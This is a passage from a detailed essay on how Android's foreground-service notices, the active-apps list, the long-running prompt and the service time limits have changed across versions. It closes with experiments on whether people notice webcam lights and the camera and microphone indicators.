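A follow-up change, in e Foundation's copy of Android's code, let developers request the delay as well as immediate display. A request for the delay overrides the usual exceptions, so developers could request it for a music player's notice, although Android does not guarantee the delay. In the same change, Android's own screen recorder requests immediate display. A later change, also in e Foundation's copy, removed the delay when a service takes over a notification its app has already posted, so Android always updates that notification immediately.

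Android 8's system notice, by contrast, had listed even the shortest jobs for at least 30 seconds. The ten-second delay makes sense if the concern is battery life, since ten seconds of work uses very little power. Android 12 also stopped most apps from starting foreground services while in the background, so the user has usually just started any service that runs unannounced for ten seconds. But a short job can still be important, since a phone agent could send a message or place an order in less than ten seconds.

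### A trial in the Android 11 preview

Google had already experimented with letting users dismiss these notices. In spring 2020, Schoon's *Android 11 DP3* reported that the third preview of Android 11 let users swipe away any notification, including ongoing ones. A dismissed ongoing notification moved to a new section called "Apps active in background", and tapping it there returned it to the drawer.

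Laird wrote the code for this in *Allow the visual dismissal of foreground service notifs*, which placed the new section at the bottom of the drawer. Laird called the section a "dungeon", after the engineers' nickname for the system notice in Android 8. Google removed the feature in the next preview. Schoon regretted the removal and thought that keeping such notices "subtly in the background" was definitely preferable.

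In the trial, a notice that the user swiped away left an entry nearby, so someone who dismissed a notice by mistake could restore it with one tap. Google did not carry this advantage over to Android 13.

### Android 13 adds a permission and a swipe

Android 13, released in August 2022, weakened the notice by requiring apps to get the user's permission before posting most notifications and by letting users swipe away individual foreground-service notices.

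According to Android Developers' *Notification runtime permission*, when a user installs an app on Android 13, the app's notifications are off until it asks for permission and the user agrees. If the user taps "Don't allow", Android blocks all of the app's channels, so the notices of its foreground services disappear from the drawer too. Notifications for media sessions, which cover most music players, are exempt, as are call notifications from apps that manage their own calls.

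When a phone upgrades to Android 13, the system automatically grants the notification permission to any app that already has a notification channel, unless the user has turned off that app's notifications. In the first months, the permission therefore mainly affected new installations.

An app can run a foreground service without permission to post notifications. It must still supply a notice, but Android does not show it in the drawer. In a developers' discussion, *Why did Android 13 remove the Foreground Service notification* (2022), the person who asked the question saw this as a loophole. Android lets foreground services do things that it forbids to ordinary background work, such as using the phone's location under a more limited permission, because users are supposed to know about these services. An app could now get the same privileges without showing the user anything if it never asked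 for permission to post notifications.

The objection is a good one. For an app that targets Android 13 or higher, the developer decides when the request appears, and Google's own guidance suggests that this might be as late as the third or fourth time the user opens the app. Until then, the user has not refused the notice but does not see it either. After the changes to Android 8, the system had distinguished between an app that hid its own notice and a user who hid it. The permission blurred this distinction, because Android treats a question that the app never asked much like a refusal. (For apps that target older versions, the system asks on the app's behalf, usually when the user first opens it.)

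Android Developers' *Behavior changes* for Android 13 states that users can dismiss foreground-service notices with a swipe by default, whatever version the app targets. The service keeps running afterwards. Reynolds, in *Update FGS notification behavior*, described two limits. The "Clear all" button leaves the notice in place, so users have to dismiss it individually, and apps still cannot dismiss the notices of their own foreground services. The second limit preserves part of the old rule, since only the user can hide a valid notice while the service is running.

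In Android 13, developers could still prevent users from swiping a notice away by marking it as ongoing. This took a single line of code, so any developer who wanted a permanent icon could have one.

### Android 14 makes ongoing notices dismissible

Android 14, released in October 2023, lets users swipe away notifications even if the app has marked them as ongoing. This change, too, applies to every app on the phone. Android Developers' *Behavior changes* for Android 14 lists several exceptions.

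| Case | What happens to an ongoing notification |
|---|---|
| The phone is locked | The user cannot swipe it away until the phone is unlocked |
| The user taps "Clear all" | It stays, which protects against accidental dismissal |
| Call notifications in Android's standard call style | The user cannot swipe it away |
| Media notifications | The user cannot swipe it away |
| Device policy controllers, which employers use to manage phones, and their supporting apps | The user cannot swipe it away |
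| The default Search Selector, a system component for choosing a search engine | The user cannot swipe it away |

Google revised these exceptions over time. At first, users could not swipe away any notification that used the call style. *Relax policy for non-dismissible calls* (Reynolds, 2023) added the condition that the app must also mark the notification as ongoing. Preinstalled apps were originally exempt as a group. A test in e Foundation's copy of the code shows that Google reversed this, so users can dismiss a preinstalled app's ongoing notification unless the app has a special exemption.

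That special exemption is a hidden setting for each app. Johnston wrote in *Add system exemption for dismissible notifications* that an app with the setting turned on can post notifications that users cannot dismiss, and that it was "only to be used by the system". Kurucz's *Dismiss Ongoing Notifications* introduced the rule about locked phones, which lets users dismiss notifications only while the device is unlocked. This prevents a stranger, or accidental touches in a pocket, from removing a notice before the phone's owner sees it.

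The exceptions confused at least one developer. In a question headed *Android 14*, the developer worried that apps could now keep playing, recording or streaming without a visible notice, and asked whether Google expected apps to stop work when the user dismissed the notice. The developer then found that the notice for Google's own YouTube Music app could not be swiped away and called this a mystery. The exemption for media notifications probably explains it. The worry was justified for recording, because none of the exceptions covers an ordinary sound recorder, which can keep running after the user swipes its notice away.

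### The list of active apps

Google's answer to the developer's worry was the list of active apps, which its documents call the Task Manager. According to the Android Open Source Project, Android 13 needed the list because once users could turn off an app's notifications, they would also lose the required notices that show what its foreground services are doing and what resources they are using. The list was meant to supply this information in another way.

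On Google's own phones, the user reaches the list by swiping down from the top of the screen. According to Android Developers' *Handle user-initiated stopping of apps running foreground services*, a button at the bottom of the notification drawer shows the number of apps running in the background. Tapping it opens a window headed "Active apps", which lists each app with a Stop button to its right. The platform document places the button more precisely in Quick Settings, the panel of switches for things like Wi-Fi that opens from the same swipe. It describes the placement as "subtle", so that the button does not get in the way of important notifications.

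The number is a count of apps with a foreground service, whatever version of Android they target. Apps running only an ordinary service or a scheduled job are not on the list, so the list covers less than the Running Services screen of 2009 did. From Android 14, the list also includes apps running one kind of job, a user-started data transfer such as a large upload. Android Developers' *User-initiated data transfer* requires these transfers to have a notification too.

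The list leaves out some apps that do run foreground services. Android Developers names system-level apps and safety apps, meaning those with Android's emergency role, and a phone in a shop's demonstration mode does not list any. Other apps appear on the list without a Stop button:

- device owner apps, which manage a whole phone for an employer or other organisation
- profile owner apps, which manage only the work section of a phone
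- persistent apps, which Android keeps running at all times
- the app that handles phone calls

The exemptions cover an entire app, even if only one of its processes qualifies. Phone makers can customise the list, but under the platform document, they must not offer a Stop button for apps essential to the phone, such as the dialler and the camera.

The treatment of system apps is less clear than the guide suggests. Park's *Apps can opt in to be stoppable in the task manager* describes system apps with foreground services as lacking a Stop button, which implies that some of them were visible. Park explained that stopping system apps could be risky, but that the blanket rule also prevented users from stopping ones that were safe to stop. The change lets phone makers name the system apps that should have the button. The company that makes a phone or its operating system may also supply its AI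 agent, so users might find that the agent has no Stop button or is missing from the list.

Phone makers have used their freedom to change the layout. On Samsung phones running One UI 5, the company's version of Android 13, the count appears in the top left corner of the Recent apps screen, according to Gadgets To Use's *Stop background app activities on Android* (2023). The developer who was puzzled by YouTube Music had read the documentation and looked for the list, but could not find it on a Samsung phone or a simulated Pixel. Many ordinary users therefore probably do not know that it exists.

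### What the Stop button ends

The button stops the whole app, although its label suggests that it stops only one activity. Android removes the app from memory, including any parts unrelated to the foreground service. Media playback ends, the notice disappears, and Android discards the app's back stack, which is its record of the screens the user had open. The app stays in the phone's history of recent apps, so the user can easily reopen it.

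A stopped app's scheduled jobs and alarms also still run at their usual times. If a user stops a weather app at noon, it may therefore still fetch a new forecast at one o'clock. Some alarms allow an app to start another foreground service from the background, as does restarting the phone. Gadgets To Use warned readers that a stopped app would launch again after a reboot, and suggested Samsung's "sleeping" setting for a more lasting result.

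User-started data transfers are the exception among jobs. Android Developers' *User-initiated data transfers* explains that Stop ends the transfer and prevents Android from rescheduling it. Most users would expect this, because the button would seem broken if an upload resumed by itself a few minutes later.

In an earlier version of Android Developers' *Foreground Services (FGS) Task Manager*, Google told developers that the system sends the app no signal when the user presses Stop. The app can only find out the next time it starts, by checking the recorded reason for its last exit. For data transfers, Google recommends that developers put their own controls in the notification so that users can stop the work gracefully.

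It makes sense for Android to stop the app without its cooperation, because a badly written app could stall if asked to stop itself, and a malicious one could ignore the request. But the app then cannot finish what it was doing or save its place. This hardly matters for a music player. If an app had filled in half of a form, or had paid for one of two train tickets, the user would have to work out what had happened.

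### A prompt after 20 hours

Android 13 also tracks foreground services and notifies users when one has been running for most of the day, so Google did not rely entirely on users opening the list. Li's *Android 13 will warn you about apps with 'excessive background battery usage'* gives the notification's wording as the app's name followed by "is running in the background for a long time. Tap to review." Tapping it opens the list of active apps.

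Android 13 alerts the user when an app's foreground service has run for at least 20 hours within a 24-hour window. Android Police's *Android 13 will alert you when an app is draining your phone's battery* reported that the prompt appears only once in 30 days for each app. A service that never stops would therefore produce about twelve prompts a year, while one that ran for 19 hours every day would produce none.

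The Android Open Source Project's *App background behavior trackers* adds that the prompt is for services that are running but "invisible", for instance because the user has dismissed the notice. The tracker is on by default. By this description, the prompt belatedly replaces the missing notice, and an app whose notice is still in the drawer should not trigger it. Google's guidance for app developers mentions only the 20-hour condition.

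A separate alert warns users about apps that use a lot of battery in 24 hours, and it can reappear after another 24. If an app's foreground-service notice is showing, Android holds the alert back until the user dismisses the notice or the service ends, and then shows it only if the heavy use continues. Android Police's list of exempt apps includes VPNs, companion apps for devices such as watches, and any app that the user has allowed unrestricted battery use. VPNs and watch apps had caused most of the complaints about Android 8, and Google seems to have concluded that warning people about them was pointless.

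The long-running prompt addresses the main weakness of a permanent notice because it is rare, and so more likely to stand out, and it names one app. But it appears only after twenty hours. If a user started a recorder by accident and swiped away its notice, the recorder could run through an entire working day and evening without triggering the prompt. That threshold is sensible for finding a forgotten app that is draining the battery. It would be useless for a phone agent that had misunderstood its instructions, since the agent would have finished long before.

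### From a notice to a list

Unlike a notice, a list informs only the users who open it. In the 2022 developers' discussion, the person who raised the loophole made much the same point, calling the list "more of menu" than a notification. Ananta Raha replied that Google had not hidden anything. Before Android 13, Raha said, a service became invisible if the user turned off the app's notices, whereas now every foreground service appears in either the drawer or the list. Raha overstated this a little, given the exemptions and the system notice that Android 8 had shown in such cases, but was right that the list is harder for an app to avoid.

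Raha was thinking about whether the information exists somewhere on the phone, and the questioner about whether it reaches the user. It is least likely to reach users who don't suspect that an app is running, because they have no reason to look.

The list is a better record than any of the earlier notices. Android builds it from its own record of which services are running, not from notifications written by developers, so it is unaffected by the tricks that worked against the notice, such as a transparent icon or two services sharing one notification. However, it gives only the names of the apps. The platform document mentions informing users about memory and battery, but the window described in the developer guide has no figures for either, and it does not distinguish an app that is playing a song from one that is recording a conversation. An app's own notice could make that distinction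 if the developer wrote it honestly.

The list's button once had a coloured dot that marked any change in the active apps since the user had last opened the list, which would have made the list more like a notice. Severson's *Update fgs manager message and remove dot* turned the dot off by default, presumably because it was, as the code describes it, an "attention grabbing dot". The dot would have helped people whose VPN is always running to notice a new app, because the only other sign is that the number of active apps has gone up by one.

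Severson also changed the message at the top of the list. The first version warned that the apps were still active even if the user was not using them, and might affect battery life. The new version added a benefit: "This improves their functionality, but it may also affect battery life." Severson did not give a reason for either change. Both made the list less alarming and users less likely to stop an app.

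The list is a clear improvement for stopping an app. The control is in the same place for every app, Android carries out the command itself, and the developer cannot change what the button does. It also works when the notice is gone. However, it stops everything the app is doing at once and does not prevent the app from starting again.

The notice probably deters developers less than it used to, because a name in a list annoys users much less than a permanent icon did. Developers also lost their main reason for using tricks to hide the notice, because users who dislike it can swipe it away. Google has come to rely more on direct rules about which services an app may start and what types it must declare.

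The list's usefulness depends on how many people open it. It may work well for those who do, but they could be a large share of Android users or hardly any. Google does not appear to have released figures on how often users open the list, how often they press Stop, or how many dismiss a foreground-service notice. It could have collected these figures. One of the later changes to the ten-second delay, in e Foundation's copy of the code, corrects how Android records whether it delayed a notice, so Google was measuring at least some of this.

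### Users who wanted the notice to stay

Many people had complained that they could not remove these notices, but when Google made them dismissible, others complained about the change. In *How to bring back permanent notifications on Android 14 and 15*, aleksmola (2025) admitted that permanent notifications were sometimes "pretty annoying", but missed them for two purposes. They showed that an app that had to run all the time, such as an antivirus program or a downloader, was still working. They also served as reminders that stayed in the drawer until the user had dealt with them, whereas now a reminder could be dismissed along with "all the other spam you get every second".

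The first of these purposes reverses Google's original aim, because Aleksmola wanted to know that an app was running when it should be, rather than when it should not. If a careless swipe can dismiss the notice, a user who finds it missing can't tell whether the app has stopped or they swiped the notice away without thinking. A user checking whether a phone agent is still working would have the same problem.

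Aleksmola's solution uses the hidden exemption that Johnston had reserved for the system. The user connects the phone to a computer, turns on the developer settings and types a command containing the name of the app. This prevents that app's ongoing notifications from being dismissed, without affecting other apps. The method worked on Android 15. It gives the user the choice that seems to be missing from Settings, and it requires a computer only because Google has not put a switch for it on the phone.

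hacker1024 (2024), in *KeepOngoing*, took a more drastic approach. KeepOngoing is a modification for phones whose owners have installed Xposed, a tool for altering how Android behaves. When Google introduced the change, it kept the old behaviour in the code behind a setting, and KeepOngoing switches that setting back. Google deleted the old code five months later, so the modification works only on early builds of Android 14, which on a Pixel means nothing after the security update of November 2023. There is little sign of demand for it. A directory of software projects showed no stars and one watcher for KeepOngoing in June 2025, eight months after its release. The app for hiding the Android 8 notice attracted far more users, although it was also far easier to install.

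The other way to keep a notice on the screen is to repost it whenever the user removes it. F. (2024) proposed this in *Ongoing notification not working on Android 14*, a thread on the forum for Automate, an app for building automated routines. F. had moved to a new phone and found that notifications that used to stay in place could now be dismissed. Automate's developer, Henrik Lindqvist, advised against reposting them: "It's probably best to honor the users' wishes and simply not show a notification."

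This is a sound rule for developers, because an app that keeps restoring a notice its users have swiped away takes back the choice Android gave them. But it did not fit F., who was the user and had made the routine, wanted its notification to stay and was trying not to dismiss it by accident. Neither Android nor the app can distinguish an accidental swipe from a deliberate one.

Dismissed notices sometimes reappear unintentionally. *Android Foreground Service restarts and a notification reappears*, a bug report on the tracker of the widely used game engine Unity, describes one case. A tester started a foreground service, swiped its notice away and closed the app, and the notice appeared again. Unity's staff reproduced this on a Pixel 9 running Android 15. According to the report, the notice should stay dismissed unless the app explicitly starts the service again.

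## 2018 to 2026: permissions, declared purposes and time limits

While Google made the notice easier to dismiss, it also added rules that limit background work even if the user never looks at the phone. The table follows the Android Developers list of changes, with Android 17 added.

| Version | New rule | Apps affected |
|---|---|---|
| Android 9 (2018) | An app needs the FOREGROUND_SERVICE permission | Those targeting Android 9 or higher |
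| Android 10 (2019) | A foreground service that uses location must declare it | Those targeting Android 10 or higher |
| Android 11 (2020) | The same for the camera and microphone | Those targeting Android 11 or higher |
| Android 12 (2021) | An app in the background mostly cannot start a foreground service | Those targeting Android 12 or higher |
| Android 14 (2023) | Every foreground service needs a declared type, usually with a matching permission | Those targeting Android 14 or higher |
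| Android 15 (2024) | Data-sync and media-processing services get 6 hours in 24 | Those targeting Android 15 or higher |
| Android 16 (2025) | Jobs started from a foreground service have time quotas | All |
| Android 17 (2026) | An app that is off the screen needs a foreground service to play sound | All, with a stricter version for those targeting Android 17 |

### Developers who accepted the notice

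A compulsory notice restrains only developers who would rather give up the background work than show the notice. Others showed it to keep their apps running.

*TYDR* (Beierle, Tran and colleagues, 2018) described a research app that recorded location, app use, light levels and many other kinds of data to study how phone use relates to personality. Task killers might have stopped the app, so the researchers moved the services that collected data most often into the foreground and added a permanent notification. They tried to make the notification useful by filling it with figures from the user's own data and letting the user choose which ones to display. Participants had agreed to the tracking, so this was a fair use of foreground services. The notification probably informed participants well, but it did not lead the researchers to collect less data.

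Pushy, a company that delivers push notifications for other developers' apps, offers those developers a foreground service that it promises Android "will never terminate", though Android can kill any app if memory runs short enough. In Pushy's sample code, the service's notification has minimum importance and reads "App is running". Pushy also supplies a ready-made dialog that developers can use to tell users that the app needs an ongoing notification to keep receiving messages, and how to hide it. Tapping OK opens the right page of Settings, where users can hide the notification without stopping the service.

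MITRE ATT&CK's *Foreground Persistence* (2019), an entry in a catalogue of attackers' methods, lists several malware families that also displayed a notice to keep running.

Ordinary apps also commonly used methods to survive Android's attempts to kill them. *Demystifying Diehard Android Apps* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found at least one of 12 such methods in about 21% of the more than 80,000 Google Play apps it examined. That figure covers all 12 methods together, so it does not show how many apps relied on foreground services.

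In a much larger study, *Rethinking Process Management for Interactive Mobile Systems*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) measured slow screen responses on 47 million Xiaomi phones in China over four months in 2022. They traced 59% of these slowdowns to apps competing for the processor, storage or memory, mostly because of "hogging" apps that stayed in the background without doing anything a user would notice. These apps kept themselves running mainly by using two processes that restarted each other or by abusing foreground services, for example by playing silent audio. Of the 100 worst apps, 56 were also on Google Play, where the researchers found the same behaviour.

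The phones in that study ran Android 10 to 12, when users generally could not swipe the notices away. The researchers, some of whom worked for Xiaomi, did not record whether the hogging apps' notices were visible, and some of the apps may have hidden them. Either way, having to supply a notice did not stop these developers from using foreground services they did not need.

### Android 9 to 12: from a permission to a ban

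Google added the FOREGROUND_SERVICE permission in Android 9. Android classes it as a "normal" permission, one with little risk to privacy, and grants it automatically without asking the user. The developer only has to name it in the app's manifest, the file that describes the app to the operating system. If the permission is missing from the manifest, Android will not create the foreground service.

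Android 9 also stopped apps from reading sensors continuously in the background unless they ran a foreground service. The requirement was meant to make users aware of the activity. However, *A Side-channel Analysis of Sensor Multiplexing for Covert Channels and Application Profiling* (2021) pointed out that a malicious developer could get the permission without asking anyone and then choose the notice's heading, text and icon. The paper proposed making the notice list every sensor the app was reading.

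Android 10 introduced service types, which label what a service does. At first, developers had to declare a type only for services that used location. Android 11 extended this requirement to services that used the camera or microphone. According to Android Developers, Google wanted developers to be "more intentional" about foreground services.

Android 12 went further with its ban on most starts from the background. Android Developers gives a long list of exemptions, including when:

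- the user taps the app's notification or widget
- the app receives a high-priority push message
- the phone restarts or changes time zone
- an alarm goes off for something the user asked for
- the phone enters or leaves an area the app is watching
- the user has turned off battery optimisation for the app

Some of these, such as a tap on a widget, are good evidence that the user wants the app to do something, but a change of time zone is not. The battery exemption also gives developers a reason to ask users to switch off a protection, as Kustom's help page did to avoid showing a notice.

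Android is stricter about the camera, microphone and location. Many users allow access to these only while they are using an app, and an app in the background does not count as in use. Even an exempt app usually cannot start a service that needs them from the background, unless the user has just tapped its notification or widget. Android 15 also narrowed the general exemptions. An app with permission to draw over other apps must now be showing something on the screen to start a service using that permission, and apps can no longer start certain types of service when the phone restarts.

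### Android 14: every service needs a purpose

Since Android 14, developers have had to give every foreground service a type. Most types have their own permission, which Android again grants at installation and users cannot revoke. If an app's work fits none of the types, Android Developers strongly recommends moving it to scheduled jobs or user-started data transfers.

Android can check some of these declarations. A microphone service will not start unless the user has allowed the app to record audio, and a screen-capture service needs the user's consent first. But Android Developers lists no such condition for data sync, media playback or remote messaging. A "special use" type covers valid work that fits no other type, and the developer justifies it in free text. For all these types, Android relies on the developer's description of what the service is doing.

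Google Play adds a human check for apps it distributes. *Understanding foreground service and full-screen intent requirements* asks developers to describe the feature that uses each foreground-service type, choose a use case, and explain how users would suffer if Android delayed or interrupted the work. Developers must also link to a video of the steps a user takes to start the feature. For a backup app, the video has to show someone starting a backup, and an automatic nightly backup does not qualify. A game soundtrack that starts by itself does not count as media playback.

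Under the same policy, Google considers users aware of a service if they started the work themselves, for instance by playing a song, or if the app shows them a clear and accurate notification. A reviewer can therefore rely on the user's own action, whereas in 2009 the notification was the main reason to assume that the user knew about a service. Google requires location services to continue a task the user began in the app and to stop as soon as that task is complete.

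How well these declarations work depends on Google Play's reviewers. Pushy tells its customers to declare the remote-messaging type, which Google describes as a way to continue a text conversation on another device. Pushy's service has a rather different purpose, which is to keep a connection open to its own notification system. A reviewer might object to this use, but Android would not block it, and apps installed from outside Google Play do not go through Play's review.

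There is some evidence that strict app review helps. Zheng and colleagues ran the same ten popular apps on five iPhones and five Android phones, and found that the Android phones were about ten times as likely to drop frames. They attributed the difference to Apple's review, which makes it hard to publish an app that plays silent audio to keep running. The test was small, and the two systems differ in many other ways.

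The researchers' own remedy was software that monitored whether an app was really using the phone's audio, GPS, Bluetooth or network connection, and froze apps that appeared to be hogging resources. On 28 million phones, this and fixes to individual apps cut slowdowns by 60% and energy use by about 11%. A frozen app keeps its work in memory, so freezing an app by mistake does less damage than killing it. Like Google's limits, the system worked without the user's attention, but false declarations would not have affected it because it relied on what apps did.

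### Android 15: six hours in twenty-four

A declared purpose does not stop a service from running all night. For apps that target Android 15, Google therefore limited two types, data sync and media processing, to six hours each in any 24-hour period. (A "short service" type, for critical work that cannot wait, already had a limit of about three minutes.)

Suppose a user starts a large backup in the evening, and the app runs it as its first data-sync service of the day. The timings below follow Android Developers' *Foreground service timeouts*.

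| Time | What happens | Time used |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | The user opens the app and starts the backup | None, because the app is on the screen |
| 21:10 | The user switches to another app | The clock starts |
| 03:10 | Android calls the service's onTimeout() method and ends its foreground status | 6 hours |
| 04:00 | The app tries to start another data-sync service, and Android refuses | 6 hours |
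| 08:00 | The user opens the app again | The clock resets to zero |

Android calls onTimeout() at 03:10 to warn the app. The service then has a few seconds to end itself by calling stopSelf(). A well-made app would save its place first so the backup could resume later. If the service does not stop in time, Android raises a fatal error that names the service and its type.

Splitting the backup among several data-sync services would not give it more time, because the services share one time limit. Media processing has a separate limit, so the same app could still spend six hours compressing videos.

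If the user had opened the app briefly at midnight, the clock would have reset, and the backup could have continued until about six in the morning. Google treats a visit to the app as a sign that the user still wants it to run. This is reasonable for a backup, but the user might only have wanted to look at a photo. Someone who opens an app every few hours may never trigger the limit, even if they do not know it is running a service.

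Still, the six-hour limit stops the backup even while the user is asleep, which no earlier notice could do. Android 13's 20-hour prompt has no effect if the user ignores it.

The main weakness of the six-hour limit is that it covers so few types of service. Music and navigation can reasonably run longer, but voice recorders, remote-messaging services and anything under "special use" are also exempt. A developer who wants a permanent service therefore has a reason to declare an exempt type, and Google Play again has to catch the misdeclaration.

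### Quotas, silent audio and geofencing

Android 16 also extended the run-time quotas on scheduled jobs to jobs that an app starts from a foreground service. Without this change, an app with a foreground service of a type with no time limit could run job after job alongside it. The quotas apply regardless of which Android version the app targets or which standard tool the developer used to create the job. Transfers that the user starts are exempt.

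Google added no new service types or time limits in Android 17, judging by the full table of changes from Android Developers. It did set memory limits for every app, based on the phone's total memory and meant to catch extreme cases. An app that is not on the screen can also now play audio only if it has a foreground service other than a short service, according to Android Developers' *Background audio hardening*. If the app targets Android 17, the service must normally also have started while the app was visible or in response to something the user did. There is an exception for alarms.

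Google said the change was meant to fix bugs, such as a frozen app waking up hours later and resuming playback. It may do little about apps that play silent audio to keep running. When an app breaks the rule, Android mutes it without an error message but does not stop its service, so a developer who was playing silence loses nothing.

Google has also started to remove uses that it previously approved. On 15 April 2026, Google (2026) announced that it would stop accepting geofencing as a reason for a foreground service on Google Play. A geofence is a boundary around a place, such as a pickup zone for drivers. An app can keep a foreground service running to detect when the phone crosses the boundary, or it can use the Geofence API, which notifies the app of the crossing. Smyth was already recommending the API for passive location tracking in 2018.

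Google's *Preview* of the new policy gave the date as 26 August 2026, and the Android Developers timeline still listed that date in the summer. Google later postponed it, and its *Policy Deadlines* now gives 27 January 2027, so geofencing remains an approved use in early December 2026.

The change should reduce background work and save power, but it will also remove some notices. An app that switches to the API no longer needs its own service while it waits, so the user sees no notice during that time, even though the phone is still checking its location for the app.

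### Did the notice deter anyone?

Google does not appear to have said that it added these rules because the notice had failed to restrain developers and needed replacing. Another possible explanation is that the notice had already deterred many developers, and the limits were for those who remained.

Studies of existing apps can only cover developers who chose to use a foreground service. They miss anyone who considered one in 2015 and decided against it because users would hate the icon. Developers used transparent icons and shared notifications, and Pushy has a dialog for hiding the notice, which suggests that the notice had drawbacks for developers.

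*Ember* (2026), a design for a private messaging system, supports parts of both readings. It uses a foreground service to receive messages without going through Google's or Apple's push services, which can leak information about who is talking to whom. The paper says that users may find the permanent notification intrusive and that, along with the battery drain, it may keep the system from spreading beyond people who care strongly about privacy. *Ember* accepts these drawbacks because it finds no other way to keep its connection open on modern Android. A notice may therefore deter developers who have a good alternative, while those without one, or who benefit greatly from keeping their apps running, show it anyway.

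That seems the most likely explanation, but it doesn't show how many developers the notice deterred. Android 13 offers a way to find out, because it made most notices dismissible for all apps at once, and Android Developers lists no new restriction on foreground services for that release. If the notice had been deterring developers, services that users had not asked for should have become more common or run for longer once the notice was easier to dismiss.

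Android 13 also added the list of active apps and the 20-hour prompt, which might have discouraged the same developers, so a flat trend would be hard to interpret. A rise despite these additions would be fairly strong evidence that the notice had been working.

Researchers could use Android 15 to test the effect of time limits, because services of every type must supply a notice but only a few types have a time limit. If developers moved long-running work from data sync to types without a limit, the six-hour limit must have constrained them in a way that the notice had not. Researchers would need to compare apps that had begun to target Android 15 with similar apps that had not. They would also need to measure how long services actually ran, since an app's manifest shows which service types it declares but not how often it uses them. Zheng and colleagues collected detailed records of running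 processes from phones, so a phone maker could take such measurements, and presumably Google could too. These measurements would miss developers who never built a foreground service, so someone would also have to interview developers who considered one and chose something else.

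## Studies of whether people notice a persistent indicator

Whether users notice an indicator is separate from whether it restrains developers, and the complaints about Android 8 don't show how many people overlooked its notice. Controlled experiments have tested other persistent indicators, mainly the light beside a laptop's webcam and the coloured dot that Android displays while an app uses the camera or microphone. More recently, researchers have tested how well people keep track of AI agents. None of these experiments used a foreground-service notice.

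"Noticing" can mean several things. Suppose a voice recorder is running on a phone by mistake. Its notice does the owner no good until it has passed four steps:

- Visible: the notice is on the screen, where the owner could see it.
- Noticed: the owner sees it and registers that it is there.
- Understood: the owner realises that an app is recording.
- Acted on: the owner stops the recording, or decides to let it continue.

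A notice can fail at any of these steps. An entry in a closed notification drawer is not visible, so an experiment that puts an indicator in plain view skips a step at which many real notices fail. The last step is hard to measure, because someone who leaves a recorder running may have missed the notice or may want the recording. The experiments on cameras and microphones avoid this ambiguity by showing people an indicator of activity they did not request.

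### The light beside the webcam

*Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people notice when a webcam starts to record them. The researchers sat 98 adults in a laboratory at identical laptops, each with a blue light next to the camera, and told them only that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Participants spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk, then filled in a short test on paper in front of the laptop. Once during each task, the webcam recorded for ten seconds and the light came on.

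Afterwards, participants answered an open question about whether anything unexpected had happened, then picked from a list of possible events that included the light, the webcam recording and the computer restarting. In the computer task, 28% mentioned the light or the webcam without prompting, and 45% picked the light from the list. Guessing may explain some of the difference, but the webcam footage suggests that it doesn't explain most of it. Of the 94 people who let the researchers use their recordings, 49% looked at the camera during those ten seconds. In the paper task, nobody mentioned the light unprompted, and 5% picked it from the list.

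All 46 people who looked at the camera during the computer task did so within four seconds, and 33 did so immediately, presumably because the light coming on caught their attention. People would have more chances to see a light that stayed on for an hour, but they might also get used to it. The experiment's main weakness as evidence about persistent indicators is that a ten-second test cannot show which effect is stronger.

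Portnoff and colleagues then tested a much bolder sign in a study of 81 new participants. For 44 of them, a translucent red camera symbol filled the screen and blinked three times, then shrank into the top right corner and blinked for another seven seconds. The other 37 had only the light.

| | Light only, first experiment (98 people) | Light only, second experiment (37 people) | Light and red symbol (44 people) |
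|---|---|---|---|
| Computer task: mentioned the indicator unprompted | 28% | 16% | 66% |
| Computer task: picked the indicator from a list | 45% | 41% | 93% |
| Computer task: picked "The webcam began recording" | 34% | 38% | 25% |
| Paper task: mentioned the indicator unprompted | 0% | 3% | 41% |
| Paper task: picked the indicator from a list | 5% | 5% | 59% |

The red symbol more than doubled the share of people who noticed something, but it did not increase the share who realised that the webcam was recording. That share fell from 38% to 25%, which could be chance. Several people described red arrows or shapes. Participants may have understood somewhat more than these answers suggest, since some may not have realised that they could pick more than one event from the list.

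The symbol differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so the experiment does not show which of these helped. Everyone also did the computer task before the paper one, so seeing the indicator in the first could have affected the result of the second, though the researchers found no clear sign that it did.

Participants had no opportunity to stop the recording, so the experiment did not measure whether they would act. In the exit survey, people said that if their own webcam came on unexpectedly they would cover the lens, look for help or, in one case, "Throw it out the window". An earlier online survey by the same researchers gives reason to doubt that they would. Of 492 people, 19 had seen their webcam light come on when they were not using the camera, and 18 of those took it for normal behaviour or human error. The other was a ransomware victim, who covered the camera with black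 tape.

### Android's camera and microphone dot

The camera and microphone dot introduced in Android 12 resembles the status-bar icon of a foreground-service notification more closely than a webcam light does, because it is small, sits at the top of the screen and has no words.

Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, tested the dot on 122 Android users. Participants did four short tasks in imitations of popular apps, which ran in the browser on their own phones. Two tasks, sending a photo on WhatsApp and making a voice call on Messenger, used the camera or microphone openly. The other two simulated hidden use. The imitation Twitter app turned on the camera while the participant posted a tweet, and the imitation Spotify app turned on the microphone while the participant looked for a song. For each participant, the dot appeared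 in one open task and one hidden task.

After every task, participants said whether the app had used the camera or microphone, and at what point. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if both parts were right. They left out two people who reported hidden use in a task where no dot was shown.

With the dot on the screen, 6 of the remaining 120 people detected the hidden use. In the open tasks, 100 of 120 gave the right answer with the dot and 93 of 120 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. People could tell that WhatsApp was using the camera because they were taking a photo with it, and the dot added very little.

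Six in 120 is very low, given that the experiment made the dot easy to notice in some ways. Participants had just read Google's description of it and tried a demonstration, and after the first task they knew what the researchers would ask. Other conditions were less favourable, since the tasks were brief, the apps were ones people tend to trust, and most participants were aged 18 to 24 and had older versions of Android on their own phones. But even among the 33 who regularly used Android 12 or later, only 4 detected the hidden use.

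Distraction explains only a small part of why people missed the hidden use. The researchers showed the 114 people who had missed it screenshots of the task, including one with the dot, and ten corrected their answers. The others either overlooked the dot in a still picture or did not connect it with the camera or microphone. Because the scoring required a correct conclusion about the app, the experiment does not show whether most people failed to notice the dot or failed to understand it.

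Guerra and colleagues also designed a bolder indicator. A pop-up showed the app's name and a camera or microphone icon, while red bands pulsed at the sides of the screen. They compared it with the dot in the same four tasks, with 38 people. Participants detected hidden use in 27 of 38 cases with the pop-up and 4 of 38 with the dot. Some had taken part in the first experiment and knew its purpose, but that would have helped them with the dot as well.

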